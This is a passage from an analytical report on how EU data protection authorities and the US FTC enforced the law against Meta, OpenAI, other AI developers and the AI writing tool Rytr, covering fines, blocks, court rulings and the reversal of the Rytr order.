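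The disagreement over Meta's advertising was more fundamental, because it concerned whether the company could keep running its business in the same way. The GDPR allows a company to use personal data without consent where this is "necessary for the performance of a contract". Meta argued that personalised advertising was part of the service it had agreed to provide on Facebook and Instagram. The Irish authority's drafts accepted that Meta could rely on this argument and mainly faulted it for explaining itself badly. In December 2022, the EDPB rejected the argument. Ireland had proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million for Facebook, but in January 2023 it fined Meta €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram.

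The change in legal interpretation probably mattered more to Meta than the money. The Irish draft would have let it carry on after rewriting its privacy notices, but the EDPB's decision meant it needed another legal justification for its main source of income. Meta turned to legitimate interest, and later in 2023 the EDPB used the urgent procedure to order final measures against that too. Meta then offered European users a choice between consenting to personalised advertising and paying for a subscription. It had used three legal justifications within about a year, although the relevant text of the GDPR had not changed.

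Meta and the Irish authority have both contested the EDPB's conclusions in court. Meta's challenges to the Facebook and Instagram decisions were still under way when the EDPB published its 2025 report. The Irish authority argued that parts of the decisions exceeded the EDPB's powers, and lost in the EU's General Court in January 2025.

Only serious disputes reach the EDPB, so these cases can't show how often authorities disagree. *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023), a report highly critical of the authorities, says that other authorities had overruled 75 percent of Ireland's decisions in EU-level cases. Only one other country had been overruled, in a single case. This suggests that the problem is specific to Ireland, although the percentage is based on a small number of decisions about some of the world's most heavily scrutinised companies.

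The disputes have since stopped. McCann FitzGerald notes that 2025 was the second year in a row without a binding decision, which the EDPB regards as a sign of growing consensus. The EDPB may be right, but the same thing would happen if other authorities had grown tired of objecting, or if lead authorities had learned to write drafts that would pass. The TikTok fine is some evidence of a real change in Ireland. At €530 million, it is more than ten times the highest fine Ireland had wanted for WhatsApp, and this time the EDPB did not have to intervene. The facts of the two cases were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

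### What websites did before the first fines

Differences in enforcement change companies' effective obligations only if companies respond to them. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied how websites responded when the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. Most websites use outside technology vendors to place advertisements, count visitors or host videos, and these vendors often receive visitors' personal data. The researchers scanned 27,303 popular websites up to 14 times between May and December, using a connection that made them appear to be visiting from France.

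Just before the deadline, the average website used 14.5 vendors. A week after it, the number had fallen by about 15 percent, with three quarters of that drop in the first few days. By the end of the year, it had returned to its level before the deadline. The use of advertising vendors, which had attracted the most attention from regulators, fell by 24 percent and was still down 6 percent in December.

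No authority fined a company in this industry until the end of 2020, so the initial drop was a response to what websites feared might happen. Johnson and colleagues think the recovery may be partly due to that fear wearing off, but they can't test this directly. Vendor use had been growing for years, and they estimate that this ordinary growth could account for about a fifth of the recovery. The spread of consent pop-ups explains less than 2 percent.

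The size of the possible fine seems to have mattered too. Websites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as those with mostly European visitors. The researchers suspect this is because fines depend on worldwide revenue, so a mainly American website risked as large a fine as a European one but had less to lose by treating its few European visitors cautiously.

The evidence on national strictness is weaker. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg measured it with a 2008 survey in which 4,835 people responsible for data in their organisations said whether their own country's authority was stricter than others in the EU. Their 2020 draft reported that this measure predicted how much of a website's cut in vendors lasted through 2018. In the 2022 version, websites with visitors in stricter countries did add back fewer vendors, but the differences were modest. Once the researchers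 accounted for other website characteristics, strictness by itself had an effect of about 0.2 vendors per site, which is too small to tell apart from chance.

The researchers found a clearer pattern involving publicity. Websites used fewer vendors when more people were searching for information about the GDPR, and this effect was weaker in countries with a reputation for strictness. This may be because companies expect lax authorities to act only when the public is paying attention and strict ones to act regardless. The researchers present this explanation as speculation and call both of their measures flawed.

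The survey in particular is hard to trust. It ranks Bulgaria and Greece as the laxest countries and Germany and Sweden as the strictest, but in noyb's figures, Bulgaria and Greece have two of the highest rates of fines per case and Sweden has one of the lowest. The authorities may have changed in the ten years after the survey, or a reputation for strictness may depend on something other than fines, such as inspections and firm letters. Other studies have found that the survey's measure predicts how the GDPR affected technology investment and website traffic, but they share the survey's weaknesses.

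The study also has no proper control group, because the GDPR changed how many websites outside Europe behaved too, and it has only one scan from before the deadline. The sudden drop in May is still convincing, because it is hard to think of anything else that would have made thousands of websites remove vendors in the same week, but the later months are much harder to interpret.

A later episode gives more direct evidence that a single authority can change behaviour. France's authority set a deadline in spring 2021 for enforcing its demands on cookies, and the researchers found that websites again reduced their use of vendors at about that time. The legislation hadn't changed, and the authority had only made enforcement more credible, although the researchers can't rule out other causes here either.

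Large vendors lost less than small ones. In the week after the GDPR took effect, concentration in the vendor market, measured by a standard index, rose 17 percent. Google's share of links between websites and vendors grew from 28.8 to 31.9 percent, even though fewer websites used its services. Websites may have kept the best product, or they may have thought a large vendor was more likely to satisfy a regulator. If the second explanation is right, uncertainty about enforcement helped the companies that authorities worried about most.

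### Fines that nobody hears about

Companies can only respond to enforcement they know about. In a noyb survey of data protection professionals, 67.4 percent said a fine against their own company would push its decision-makers towards compliance, and 61.5 percent said the same of fines against other organisations. These are opinions collected by a group that campaigns for more fines, but they suggest that much of a fine's effect is on companies that don't have to pay it.

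Authorities differ widely in how much they reveal about their fines. A 2025 study by Baquero and colleagues assessed how fully 23 authorities disclose their fines and how good the information is. According to Surfshark's summary, Cyprus, Finland, Greece, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain ranked highest, and Germany, Slovakia and Austria ranked lowest. *Predicting the Amount of GDPR Fines* (2020) had already found detailed documents from Hungary and Spain but often only short press releases from Germany.

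The three countries at the bottom of that ranking imposed just over half of all the fines in the EDPB's 2025 table. The ranking covers only disclosure, so it can't show whether companies in those countries comply less. But a Slovak company that never reads about its competitors' fines must estimate its risk of a fine mostly from its own experience. It could easily believe that the Slovak authority hardly ever acts, even though that authority fines more often than any other in Europe.

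## What did data protection authorities demand of AI developers?

The GDPR doesn't mention chatbots or language models, so when ChatGPT became popular, European authorities had to apply a few general duties to it. A company needs one of the six legal bases listed in the law before it uses personal data. It must tell people what it does with their data, keep the data accurate and take appropriate protective measures, with particular care for children. These duties don't settle what a developer owes someone whose old forum posts are in a training set, or whether a developer breaks the law when its chatbot invents a person's biography.

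Until February 2024, OpenAI had no recognised EU establishment and therefore no lead authority, so each national authority could act on its own territory. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), but let the service run, while Italy's authority, the Garante, blocked it.

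### Nine conditions for ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and partial payment card details. Ten days later, the Garante's president ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended access there.

The order covered much more than the bug. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the later decision fining OpenAI, lists the authority's original concerns: OpenAI hadn't told people that it trained models on their data, seemed to have no legal basis for doing so, produced false statements about them, and didn't check users' ages although the service was meant for people over 13. On 11 April, the Garante offered to suspend the block if OpenAI met nine conditions, which the table groups by subject.

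| Subject | What the Garante demanded | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A notice explaining training to users and non-users, visible before sign-up | Published a notice and linked it from the home, login and registration pages |
| Legal basis | Stop relying on a contract with users, and choose consent or legitimate interest | Chose legitimate interest |
| Right to object | Tools for users and non-users to object to training | Added online forms for objecting and requesting deletion |
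| Accuracy | A way to correct false personal data, or delete it if correction was impossible | Accepted requests by form or email, and kept researching correction |
| Children | An age gate at once, and proper age verification by 30 September | Added a gate based on declared age, then chose the company Yoti to verify ages |
| Publicity | A campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, agreed with the Garante | Ran a newspaper interview, two newspaper notices and a web page, and prepared a video, without prior agreement |

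ANSA (2023) reported that ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after the Garante had received OpenAI's account of these changes. The block had lasted about four weeks.

In its condition on legal basis, the Garante ruled out a contract with users as OpenAI's justification for training, as the EDPB had done four months earlier for Meta's advertising. But the Garante didn't confirm that either of the remaining options was lawful. In Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), the press release announcing the conditions, the authority reserved the right to investigate whichever one OpenAI picked.

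The Garante accepted a weaker age gate than it had ordered. Its order required OpenAI to exclude everyone who declared an age under 18. OpenAI instead excluded users who declared an age under 13 and admitted teenagers who confirmed that a parent had agreed. The service still resumed, and the Garante later counted the gate in OpenAI's favour when it set the fine.

The Garante also declined to choose a method of age verification. OpenAI suggested five, including Italy's public digital identity system and credit card checks, and the Garante replied that the choice was the company's responsibility. In September, OpenAI proposed that users show Yoti an identity document or take a selfie from which software would estimate their age. The estimate had an average error of 1.79 years, which is large for telling a 12-year-old from a 14-year-old.

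### A fine that left the main question open

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI in December 2024, equal to about 1.6 percent of the company's 2023 turnover. Of the fine, €9 million was for poor transparency, missing age checks and failing to show that OpenAI had chosen a legal basis before launch. ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, but OpenAI's first drafts of the relevant assessments dated from 24 February 2023.

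This finding concerned timing and records. The Garante didn't decide whether legitimate interest can justify training a model on data from the web, a question other developers wanted answered. It considered that issue and ChatGPT's inaccurate statements about people to be continuing after OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became its recognised EU establishment, so it referred both to the Irish authority, which was the lead authority by then.

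The Garante fined OpenAI another €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, over the publicity campaign. It objected that OpenAI had not agreed the content with it in advance and that a few newspaper items would not reach the millions of people whose data OpenAI might have used. The GDPR does not require companies to advertise on the radio. The Garante had created that duty as a condition for lifting the block, and it fined OpenAI far more for breaking it than for the data breach that started the case.

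The remaining €320,000 was for not reporting the breach to the Garante. OpenAI had reported it to the Irish authority within 72 hours, but Ireland had no special role at that point, and the breach had potentially affected 440 people in Italy.

OpenAI argued that it was a small research organisation, that it hadn't expected ChatGPT's success, and that the GDPR began to apply only once people in the EU had discovered the service. The Garante answered that offering a free service to the whole world was enough for the GDPR to apply, and that a lack of resources doesn't excuse a breach. On this reading, a developer must have its legal basis and privacy notices ready on the first day of a "research preview", however few users it expects.

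### How an Irish office undid the Italian fine

OpenAI went to court to challenge the fine and the further six-month publicity campaign ordered with it. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. It held that the Garante's power to decide the case had ended on 15 February 2024, when the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary.

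The Garante had argued that only continuing breaches moved to Ireland, while those already over stayed with Italy. The dispute depended largely on one word in a 2019 EDPB opinion, which described its subject as "mainly" continuing breaches. The court took "mainly" to mean that finished breaches could move too, as long as no authority had issued a final decision. It added that separating the two kinds would force judges to examine the substance of a case just to decide which authority could bring it. Other authorities investigating OpenAI had already sent their files to Ireland.

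Lawyers disagree about what happens to the accusations against OpenAI. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) expects Ireland to take them up, so that the file "merely changes hands". *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, doubts that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there, which would leave no authority able to punish it. This doubt is serious because the Rome court didn't explain where Ireland's power over that period would come from. The critique suggests that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

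The ruling gives a foreign developer under investigation in several countries a reason to get an EU office recognised before any of them reaches a decision. OpenAI may not have set up its Irish company for this reason. It incorporated the company four days after the data breach and before Italy's block, and the court made no finding about OpenAI's intentions (PPC Land, 2026).

The annulment did not affect the 2023 orders, which OpenAI had not challenged in this case. The court also recognised that national authorities keep their urgent powers, so an authority in Italy's position can still block a service for a short time but may lose the power to fine the provider afterwards.

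### Replika, DeepSeek and Character.AI

The Garante had taken the same approach with a smaller company before it acted against ChatGPT. In February 2023 it blocked Replika, a chatbot that acts as a virtual friend or partner, because it had no working age check and gave children unsuitable replies. In April 2025 the Garante fined Replika's American developer, Luka, €5 million. As with OpenAI, it found that the company had not identified a legal basis for processing personal data in time and had not explained that processing clearly to users. The Garante also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

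The Garante asked DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular in January 2025, what data it collected and whether it used them for training. The companies behind the service replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them, and the Garante blocked them within days. Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as still in force in March 2026. OpenAI had faced a similar order but was back in a month because it negotiated. Much of the difference between the two outcomes comes from the companies' willingness to deal with the regulator, rather than from any measured difference in how they treated personal data.

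In July 2026, the Garante fined the American company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with virtual characters, €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reports gaps in the privacy notice, a late impact assessment, and weak age checks and protection of minors. The company had also been late in naming an EU representative, which the GDPR requires of many companies with no EU establishment, so the Rome ruling probably didn't prevent Italy from fining it. The fine is about 1 percent of OpenAI's, though it covered broadly similar subjects. The company may be smaller or its breaches less serious.

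### One plan to train on public posts

The Italian cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the regulator. Meta's plan to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts is a better test, because several authorities and a court looked at the same company, data and legal basis.

Meta announced in 2024 that it would train AI on adults' public posts, relying on its legitimate interest in developing AI. People could object, but Meta wouldn't ask for their consent. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, arguing that Meta needed opt-in consent. In June, after what Cross-Border Data Forum calls intensive engagement, the Irish data protection authority got Meta to agree to pause the plan without issuing an order or finding a breach.

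Two months later, the same authority asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. The case ended in September 2024, when X made permanent its promise to stop. The promise covered posts from between 7 May and 1 August, so it too left open whether such training could ever be lawful. X had already begun using the posts, whereas Meta halted its plans before training began, which is probably why the authority sued X but only talked to Meta.

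Ireland then asked the EDPB for a common position, and the Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December of that year.

### The three steps in Opinion 28/2024

Under the opinion, legitimate interest can justify both training and running an AI model, but only if the developer passes a three-step test.

First, the developer must name an interest that is lawful, clearly described and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's examples include building a chatbot to assist users and improving fraud detection. Most developers will pass this step easily.

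The second step is necessity, where the developer must show that the data serve that interest and that it has no less intrusive way to achieve the same result, such as training on less personal data or none. An official can reject the plan at this step if they think a model would be nearly as good without old family photographs, but will let it pass if they accept that models need as much data as possible.

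Finally, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest. Much depends on whether those people could reasonably expect this use of their data. The opinion lists relevant facts, such as whether a post was public, where the developer got it and whether the person knew it was online, but does not specify how much weight each carries. A developer can also change the outcome by adding safeguards, such as leaving out certain sources, letting people object before training begins, or filtering the model's output.

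The EDPB took the same approach to whether a finished model contains personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of someone extracting personal data from it, or getting that data by accident through ordinary questions, is "insignificant". Authorities must judge this model by model from the developer's documentation. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority may order the developer to delete the training data or even the model. The opinion leaves out some hard topics, including the GDPR's stricter rules on sensitive data such as health and religion, which people often mention in public posts.

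So the opinion gives every authority the same questions but leaves each authority to answer most of them itself. Perhaps the authorities couldn't agree on more than that. Hamburg's authority, for example, had argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model doesn't store personal data.

### Dublin, Hamburg and Cologne

Meta returned with a revised plan in spring 2025. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, Meta had improved its notices and objection process, removed identifying details from the training data, and added filters to the model's output. The Forum says the new conditions "bore little resemblance to its original proposal". That seems to overstate the change, since Meta still relied on legitimate interest and still used the posts of everyone who didn't object.

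The Irish authority announced in May that it would not stop the plan, but it gave no formal approval. It also demanded a report by October on whether the safeguards worked.

The Hamburg authority, which is responsible for Meta's German office, wasn't satisfied and opened urgent proceedings to impose a three-month ban on training on the data of people in Germany. Meanwhile, a consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction.

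On 23 May 2025 the court refused. It found that Meta had a legitimate purpose, that no milder method would have been as effective, and that Meta's interest prevailed. It relied on the facts that the posts were already public, that Meta had removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and that users could object or make their posts private. It also noted that the Irish authority had reached the same conclusion. But the court examined the case only summarily, in interim proceedings, so the judgment gives other developers weaker support than it appears to.

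Hamburg then dropped its case, saying that an isolated German procedure was the wrong way to resolve a disagreement between European authorities. Meta began training at the end of May.

noyb, Hamburg, Dublin and Cologne had all read the same sentence of the GDPR. For noyb, "legitimate interests" could not cover this training without consent. Dublin and Cologne thought that it could, given notice, a way out and some technical protection. Hamburg never issued a decision that would have spelled out its own reading. Since Ireland was the lead authority, its willingness to tolerate the plan mattered most, and Meta's effective obligation became the list of safeguards it had worked out with Dublin. A smaller developer that scrapes the same kind of posts has no direct relationship with the people who wrote them, so it can't notify them through an app, and it can't assume that the same list would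 be enough.

### A proposal to write the answer into law

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to settle part of this dispute in a wider package to simplify EU digital law. A new article of the GDPR would state that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. Developers would still have to show that the processing is necessary and pass the balancing step, and they would also have to give people an unconditional right to object.

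The proposal would therefore confirm the first step of the EDPB's test, which was the easiest to pass, and leave the other two to officials. It might still have a considerable practical effect, because an authority would find it harder to argue that training always requires consent. The right to object without giving a reason would be stronger than the GDPR's ordinary right to object. In June 2026, ADVANT Nctm still treated the package's outcome as open, and everyone involved in the OpenAI and Meta cases worked from the unamended text.

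### What changed without a final finding

As of March 2026, no authority other than Italy's had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. No fine against OpenAI had survived, but the company had changed its product within a month of Italy's block, and Meta had held back its training for almost a year.

A block works faster than a fine because the company might never have to pay a fine. Once an authority has cut off a market (ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023), the loss is certain and grows every day until the two sides agree. The company also has little time to argue that the authority has misread the law.

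It is less clear how much the authorities caused. Cross-Border Data Forum credits them with pushing OpenAI to add an opt-out, publish a European privacy policy and establish itself in Europe, and says OpenAI would have done none of this voluntarily. There is good evidence for the opt-out, since OpenAI itself told the Garante that it gave non-users a way to opt out of training only after the authority intervened. But OpenAI's draft assessments and Irish company predate the block, so it had already started preparing for European law.

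Other developers also learned little from quick settlements. They could copy OpenAI's forms or Meta's filters, but neither case showed whether a court would find their own training lawful.

Some of these changes, such as age checks and filters that stop a model from revealing private details, also make a chatbot safer in the ordinary sense, but the overlap is limited. At its hearing, OpenAI told Garante Privacy that experts had tested GPT-4 for harmful answers before its release. When the authority listed the measures that reduced the fine, it credited OpenAI for its privacy notices, age gate and limits on personal data in training, but did not mention the safety testing.

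## How did the US Federal Trade Commission change its demands on AI companies without a new law?

The FTC regulates AI mostly with a phrase that Congress wrote in 1938. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". From 2021 the agency used it to make companies destroy face recognition models, test software for bias and stop selling a writing tool. Congress hadn't changed the phrase, but in December 2025 the agency decided that its complaint about the writing tool had never described a breach of the law.

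### What makes a practice deceptive or unfair

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) takes a three-part test for deception from earlier court decisions. First, the company must have made a claim, left something out or engaged in some practice. Second, this must be likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably. Third, it must be material, which roughly means that it could affect what people buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to find a customer who was misled. A company that advertises a chatbot as a substitute for a lawyer, without checking whether the chatbot is any good, clearly meets this test.

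A company's practice can be unfair even if the company told no lies. Under the Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Suppose a shop's cameras wrongly flag 50 innocent customers a year and help to catch 500 thieves. Customers can't avoid the cameras if they don't know about them, but the Act has no rule for weighing humiliating searches of innocent people against catching thieves, so the commissioners have to decide how much each counts.

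The unfairness test limits an agency that once went further than Congress would tolerate. According to Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), the FTC proposed in 1978 to restrict television advertisements for sugary food during children's programmes. The Washington Post's editorial board mocked it as a "national nanny", and Congress curbed the agency's powers. The FTC set out its modern approach to unfairness in 1980, and Congress wrote the test into the FTC Act in 1994.

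### How one company's settlement guides the others

An FTC case usually starts with a confidential investigation. If the staff think a company has broken the law, they draft a complaint and negotiate a consent order. The commissioners vote on the documents, publish them for 30 days of comment and then vote again. The final order often lasts 20 years. It binds only the company that signed it, and no judge decides whether the complaint was right.

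These orders matter because Section 5 is otherwise fairly weak. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's usual way of recovering consumers' money in court. But once a company is under an order, each violation of that order can cost it more than $50,000, so the agency has good reason to negotiate detailed terms.

In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued that the FTC's settlements work much like judge-made law. More than fifteen years of privacy enforcement had produced hardly any court rulings, but lawyers studied each new complaint and order to learn what the agency would accept, and advised their clients accordingly. The FTC at first held companies to their own privacy promises, then gradually came to expect certain protections from all companies.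 Solove and Hartzog thought some of its standards had become so specific that they resembled rules.

Companies settle for many reasons besides guilt. In a dissent printed in the Federal Register (2024), Melissa Holyoak, then a Republican commissioner, argued that the FTC should not use settlements to advance claims that a court would probably reject, because other companies follow the settlements and change their behaviour out of fear. In a merger case in the same issue, a dissenting commissioner added that litigation is so expensive that companies will pay to settle even when the theory against them is bad.

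Settlements also give poor notice of what the law requires. A consent order sets out a company's future obligations, so its competitors can't tell which terms reflect existing law and which the company accepted only to end the case. A federal appeals court accepted this point in 2015, in a case about data breaches at the hotel company Wyndham, but still held that Section 5 had given Wyndham fair notice. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a "reasonable" security programme, because the order was too vague to enforce. The FTC responded by writing more specific orders.

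Solove and Hartzog's comparison of FTC settlements to common law describes companies' behavior well, but it fits the agency less well because no doctrine of precedent binds a new majority of commissioners to an old settlement.

### From deleting data to deleting models

Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, settled with the FTC in January 2021. The FTC alleged that the company had told users it wouldn't apply face recognition unless they switched it on, although it was on by default for most of them. Everalbum had also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and had used customers' photos to develop face recognition technology that it sold to businesses.

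The order required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, called this a course correction because the FTC had let earlier offenders keep technology built on data they shouldn't have used. In March 2022 the agency obtained a similar order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose Kurbo app had collected data from children as young as eight without proper parental consent. WW also paid $1.5 million, because the case relied on a children's privacy law that allows fines for a first offence.

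The FTC began demanding the destruction of models by changing what it asked for in settlements. It didn't need a new statute to do this, even though Section 5 doesn't mention models. The change gave developers far more to lose from being caught than a modest fine would. A company that only has to delete data can keep the product it built with that data, whereas deleting the model may mean starting again. A developer could respond by recording which data went into which model, so that a problem with one source doesn't endanger everything. But Everalbum and WW had fairly narrow systems, so their orders are a poor guide to what the agency would demand if a small share of a large language model's training data turned out to be tainted.

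In December 2023 the FTC went beyond deletion in a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The company had used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the complaint, the system produced thousands of false matches and was more likely to produce them in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Employees followed customers, searched them or told them to leave. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

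The FTC called this unfair because Rite Aid had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Among other failures, it had not tested the system's accuracy, had used poor-quality images and had given employees too little training. The order banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years and made it delete the images and any models derived from them. If it later adopted another automated biometric security system, it would have to assess the risks in writing, test the system before use and at least once a year after that, and check whether errors fell more heavily on people of a particular race, sex or age. It would also have to tell customers about the system, investigate their complaints, and shut the system down if it couldn't control the risks.

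Alvaro Bedoya, then a Democratic commissioner, described the Rite Aid order as a baseline for what companies should do about algorithmic fairness. A retailer's lawyer could turn it into a checklist within a day, so it is a good example of what Solove and Hartzog had described. But its legal basis is weaker than its detail suggests, because Rite Aid had little to gain by fighting over the terms. The company said it disagreed with the allegations, but it was in bankruptcy when it settled and had stopped using the system three years earlier.

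### Rytr and the fake reviews

On 25 September 2024 the FTC (2024) announced a group of cases called Operation AI Comply. Most fitted the ordinary test for deception, because the companies had allegedly made false claims about their own products. DoNotPay had advertised an "AI lawyer", and three other businesses had promised that AI would help customers make money from online shops.

The case against Rytr, a small company that sold an AI writing assistant, was different because the FTC's *Complaint* did not accuse the company of lying to anyone. It concerned one of the service's 43 functions, "Testimonial & Review", which Rytr had offered since April 2021. A user typed in a few words and chose a tone, and the tool wrote a detailed review. When one user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", it produced an enthusiastic account from a dog owner whose pet smelled better and shed less.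 A subscriber could generate unlimited reviews for $29 a month.

According to the complaint, 24 subscribers had each produced more than 10,000 reviews. One produced over 83,000 for removal companies. Another produced more than 39,200 in December 2022, or over 1,200 a day, for replica designer handbags and watches.

The FTC alleged that Rytr had given its users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive consumers, an old theory that makes a supplier liable for equipping someone else to commit fraud. It also alleged that the service was unfair because it was likely to flood the market with fake reviews, readers couldn't tell them from real ones, and the tool had almost no legitimate use to offset the harm.

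The vote was 3–2, with Ferguson and Holyoak against. The commissioners disagreed about whether the maker of the tool had broken the law, but not about fake reviews in general. A month earlier, they had voted 5–0 for a rule that bans fake reviews, including those written by AI, as Truth in Advertising's *The Growing AI Conundrum* notes.

Ferguson traced the "means and instrumentalities" theory to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that put false wool labels on its goods. The retailers knew the truth but their customers didn't, and the Court held the manufacturer responsible. The FTC later used the theory against makers of punch boards, which were useful only for illegal lotteries, and against organisers of pyramid schemes who wrote the misleading sales pitches that others repeated. Ferguson argued that Rytr fitted neither pattern, because it had made no misleading statement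 and a customer could use its tool to draft an honest review. He wrote that under the majority's theory, the makers of pencils and word processors would also be liable.

Ferguson accepted that the FTC can act against the supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses if the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to deceive. The agency had recently conceded much the same point when, after businesses complained, it removed a similar provision from a rule on impersonation and proposed a new version that required knowledge. Ferguson also thought the case threatened free speech and came too early in the development of AI, and he wrote that Congress had not given the FTC power to regulate AI as such.

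Holyoak concentrated on unfairness. She considered the injury speculative because the complaint didn't identify a single Rytr review that anyone had posted. She also argued that the majority had given no weight to the time the tool saved. She suggested that even an inaccurate draft might help if it reminded a dog owner to mention that the shampoo had made the shedding worse.

Some outside lawyers were also surprised. Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* notes that the agency normally pairs this theory with an allegation that someone deceived consumers. Consumer groups defended the case. Truth in Advertising (2024) stressed that users could get a review without entering anything about their own experience. Consumer Federation of America's *Coalition Submits Comments to FTC On Generative AI Fake Review Case* describes a coalition that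 wanted the FTC to go further and make companies restrict outputs when a prompt is clearly meant to break the law. That would have been a significant new duty for every developer of a general chatbot, introduced through a case against a company that earned $3.8 million in a year.

The final order, which the outgoing majority approved in December 2024, was narrower. It barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to or promoted for generating reviews, and required the company to file compliance reports and keep records. The order was due to last 20 years but ended after one year.

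### Why the FTC withdrew the order

President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and made Ferguson the FTC's chair. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which told the agency to review its existing orders and try to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December the FTC set the Rytr order aside. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, described this as the agency's first action to carry out the plan. The vote was 2–0, with Ferguson and Mark Meador the only commissioners left.

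In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the two commissioners largely adopted the dissents. They wrote that the complaint failed to show that Rytr knew of any unlawful use or that anyone had published the reviews. They also found that the complaint had not shown a likely injury or properly weighed the tool's benefits. They reasoned that without a violation, the original order did nothing for consumers and could only burden innovation.

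Plenty of evidence suggests that this reversal was political. The law allows the FTC to reopen an order if facts or law have changed, or if the public interest requires it. The commissioners relied on the public interest and cited no new facts about Rytr or new court decisions. They opened with the president's executive order on AI and treated the old settlement as contrary to his plan. They criticised the complaint for asserting without evidence that the tool had no real use, but they offered no evidence that the order had held back innovation. All three members of the 2024 majority had left by then. Khan had resigned, and the president had fired Slaughter and Bedoya.

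There is also a strong case that the agency was correcting legal overreach. Ferguson and Holyoak made their arguments in September 2024, before the election and long before the Action Plan, so nobody could have invented them to justify the plan. The 2024 complaint contained no example of a published fake review, which one would expect it to include. It would also have been odd for the agency to keep a company under an order for 19 more years if it no longer believed the company had done anything wrong.

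The dissents probably had the better argument about deception, because the FTC seems not to have shown what Rytr knew. They are less convincing on unfairness. The Act's test is whether injury is "likely", and it is hard to think of an honest reason to write 1,200 reviews a day for replica handbags. A majority concerned mainly with legal overreach could have narrowed the order to high-volume use or investigated whether anyone had posted the reviews. The majority had little incentive to do either, because Rytr agreed to the withdrawal and no other party was there to defend the order. As a result, no court has tested the original settlement or its withdrawal.

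Rytr had already dropped the review function by the time of the 2024 dissents, so the new decision mostly gave it permission to bring the function back. Its customers still can't post fake reviews, because the 2024 rule is separate from the Rytr order. The decision changed more for other developers, who in 2024 had reason to fear liability for selling a tool that customers might misuse. After December 2025 they could expect the FTC not to act against them unless it could show that they knew about the misuse. But the commissioners rejected this complaint on its particular allegations, and a later FTC could revive the theory using a few published reviews and an internal email as evidence.

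### What the FTC has pursued since

The agency has kept bringing cases over false claims about AI. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector as 98 percent accurate when its accuracy in tests was 53 percent. In the order releasing Rytr, the agency cited its case against DoNotPay as the kind it would continue to bring.

In September 2025 the FTC also ordered Alphabet, Character.AI's developer, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots, products like Replika, for harm to children and teenagers. It asked how the companies make money from users' attention and enforce their age limits. The FTC can demand such information for a study without alleging that anyone has broken the law, but, as with the AI Office's letters, companies may start testing just because they were asked about it.

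In July 2026 the FTC moved towards a broader reading of deception. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the agency proposed a policy statement warning companies that they risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to satisfy state AI laws such as Colorado's. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the agency asked for public comment. The theory appears to be that people expect a model's answers to be free of hidden adjustments. It stretches Section 5 further than a case about a false accuracy figure does, and it is in some tension with Ferguson's earlier view that the agency shouldn't bend the law to reach AI.

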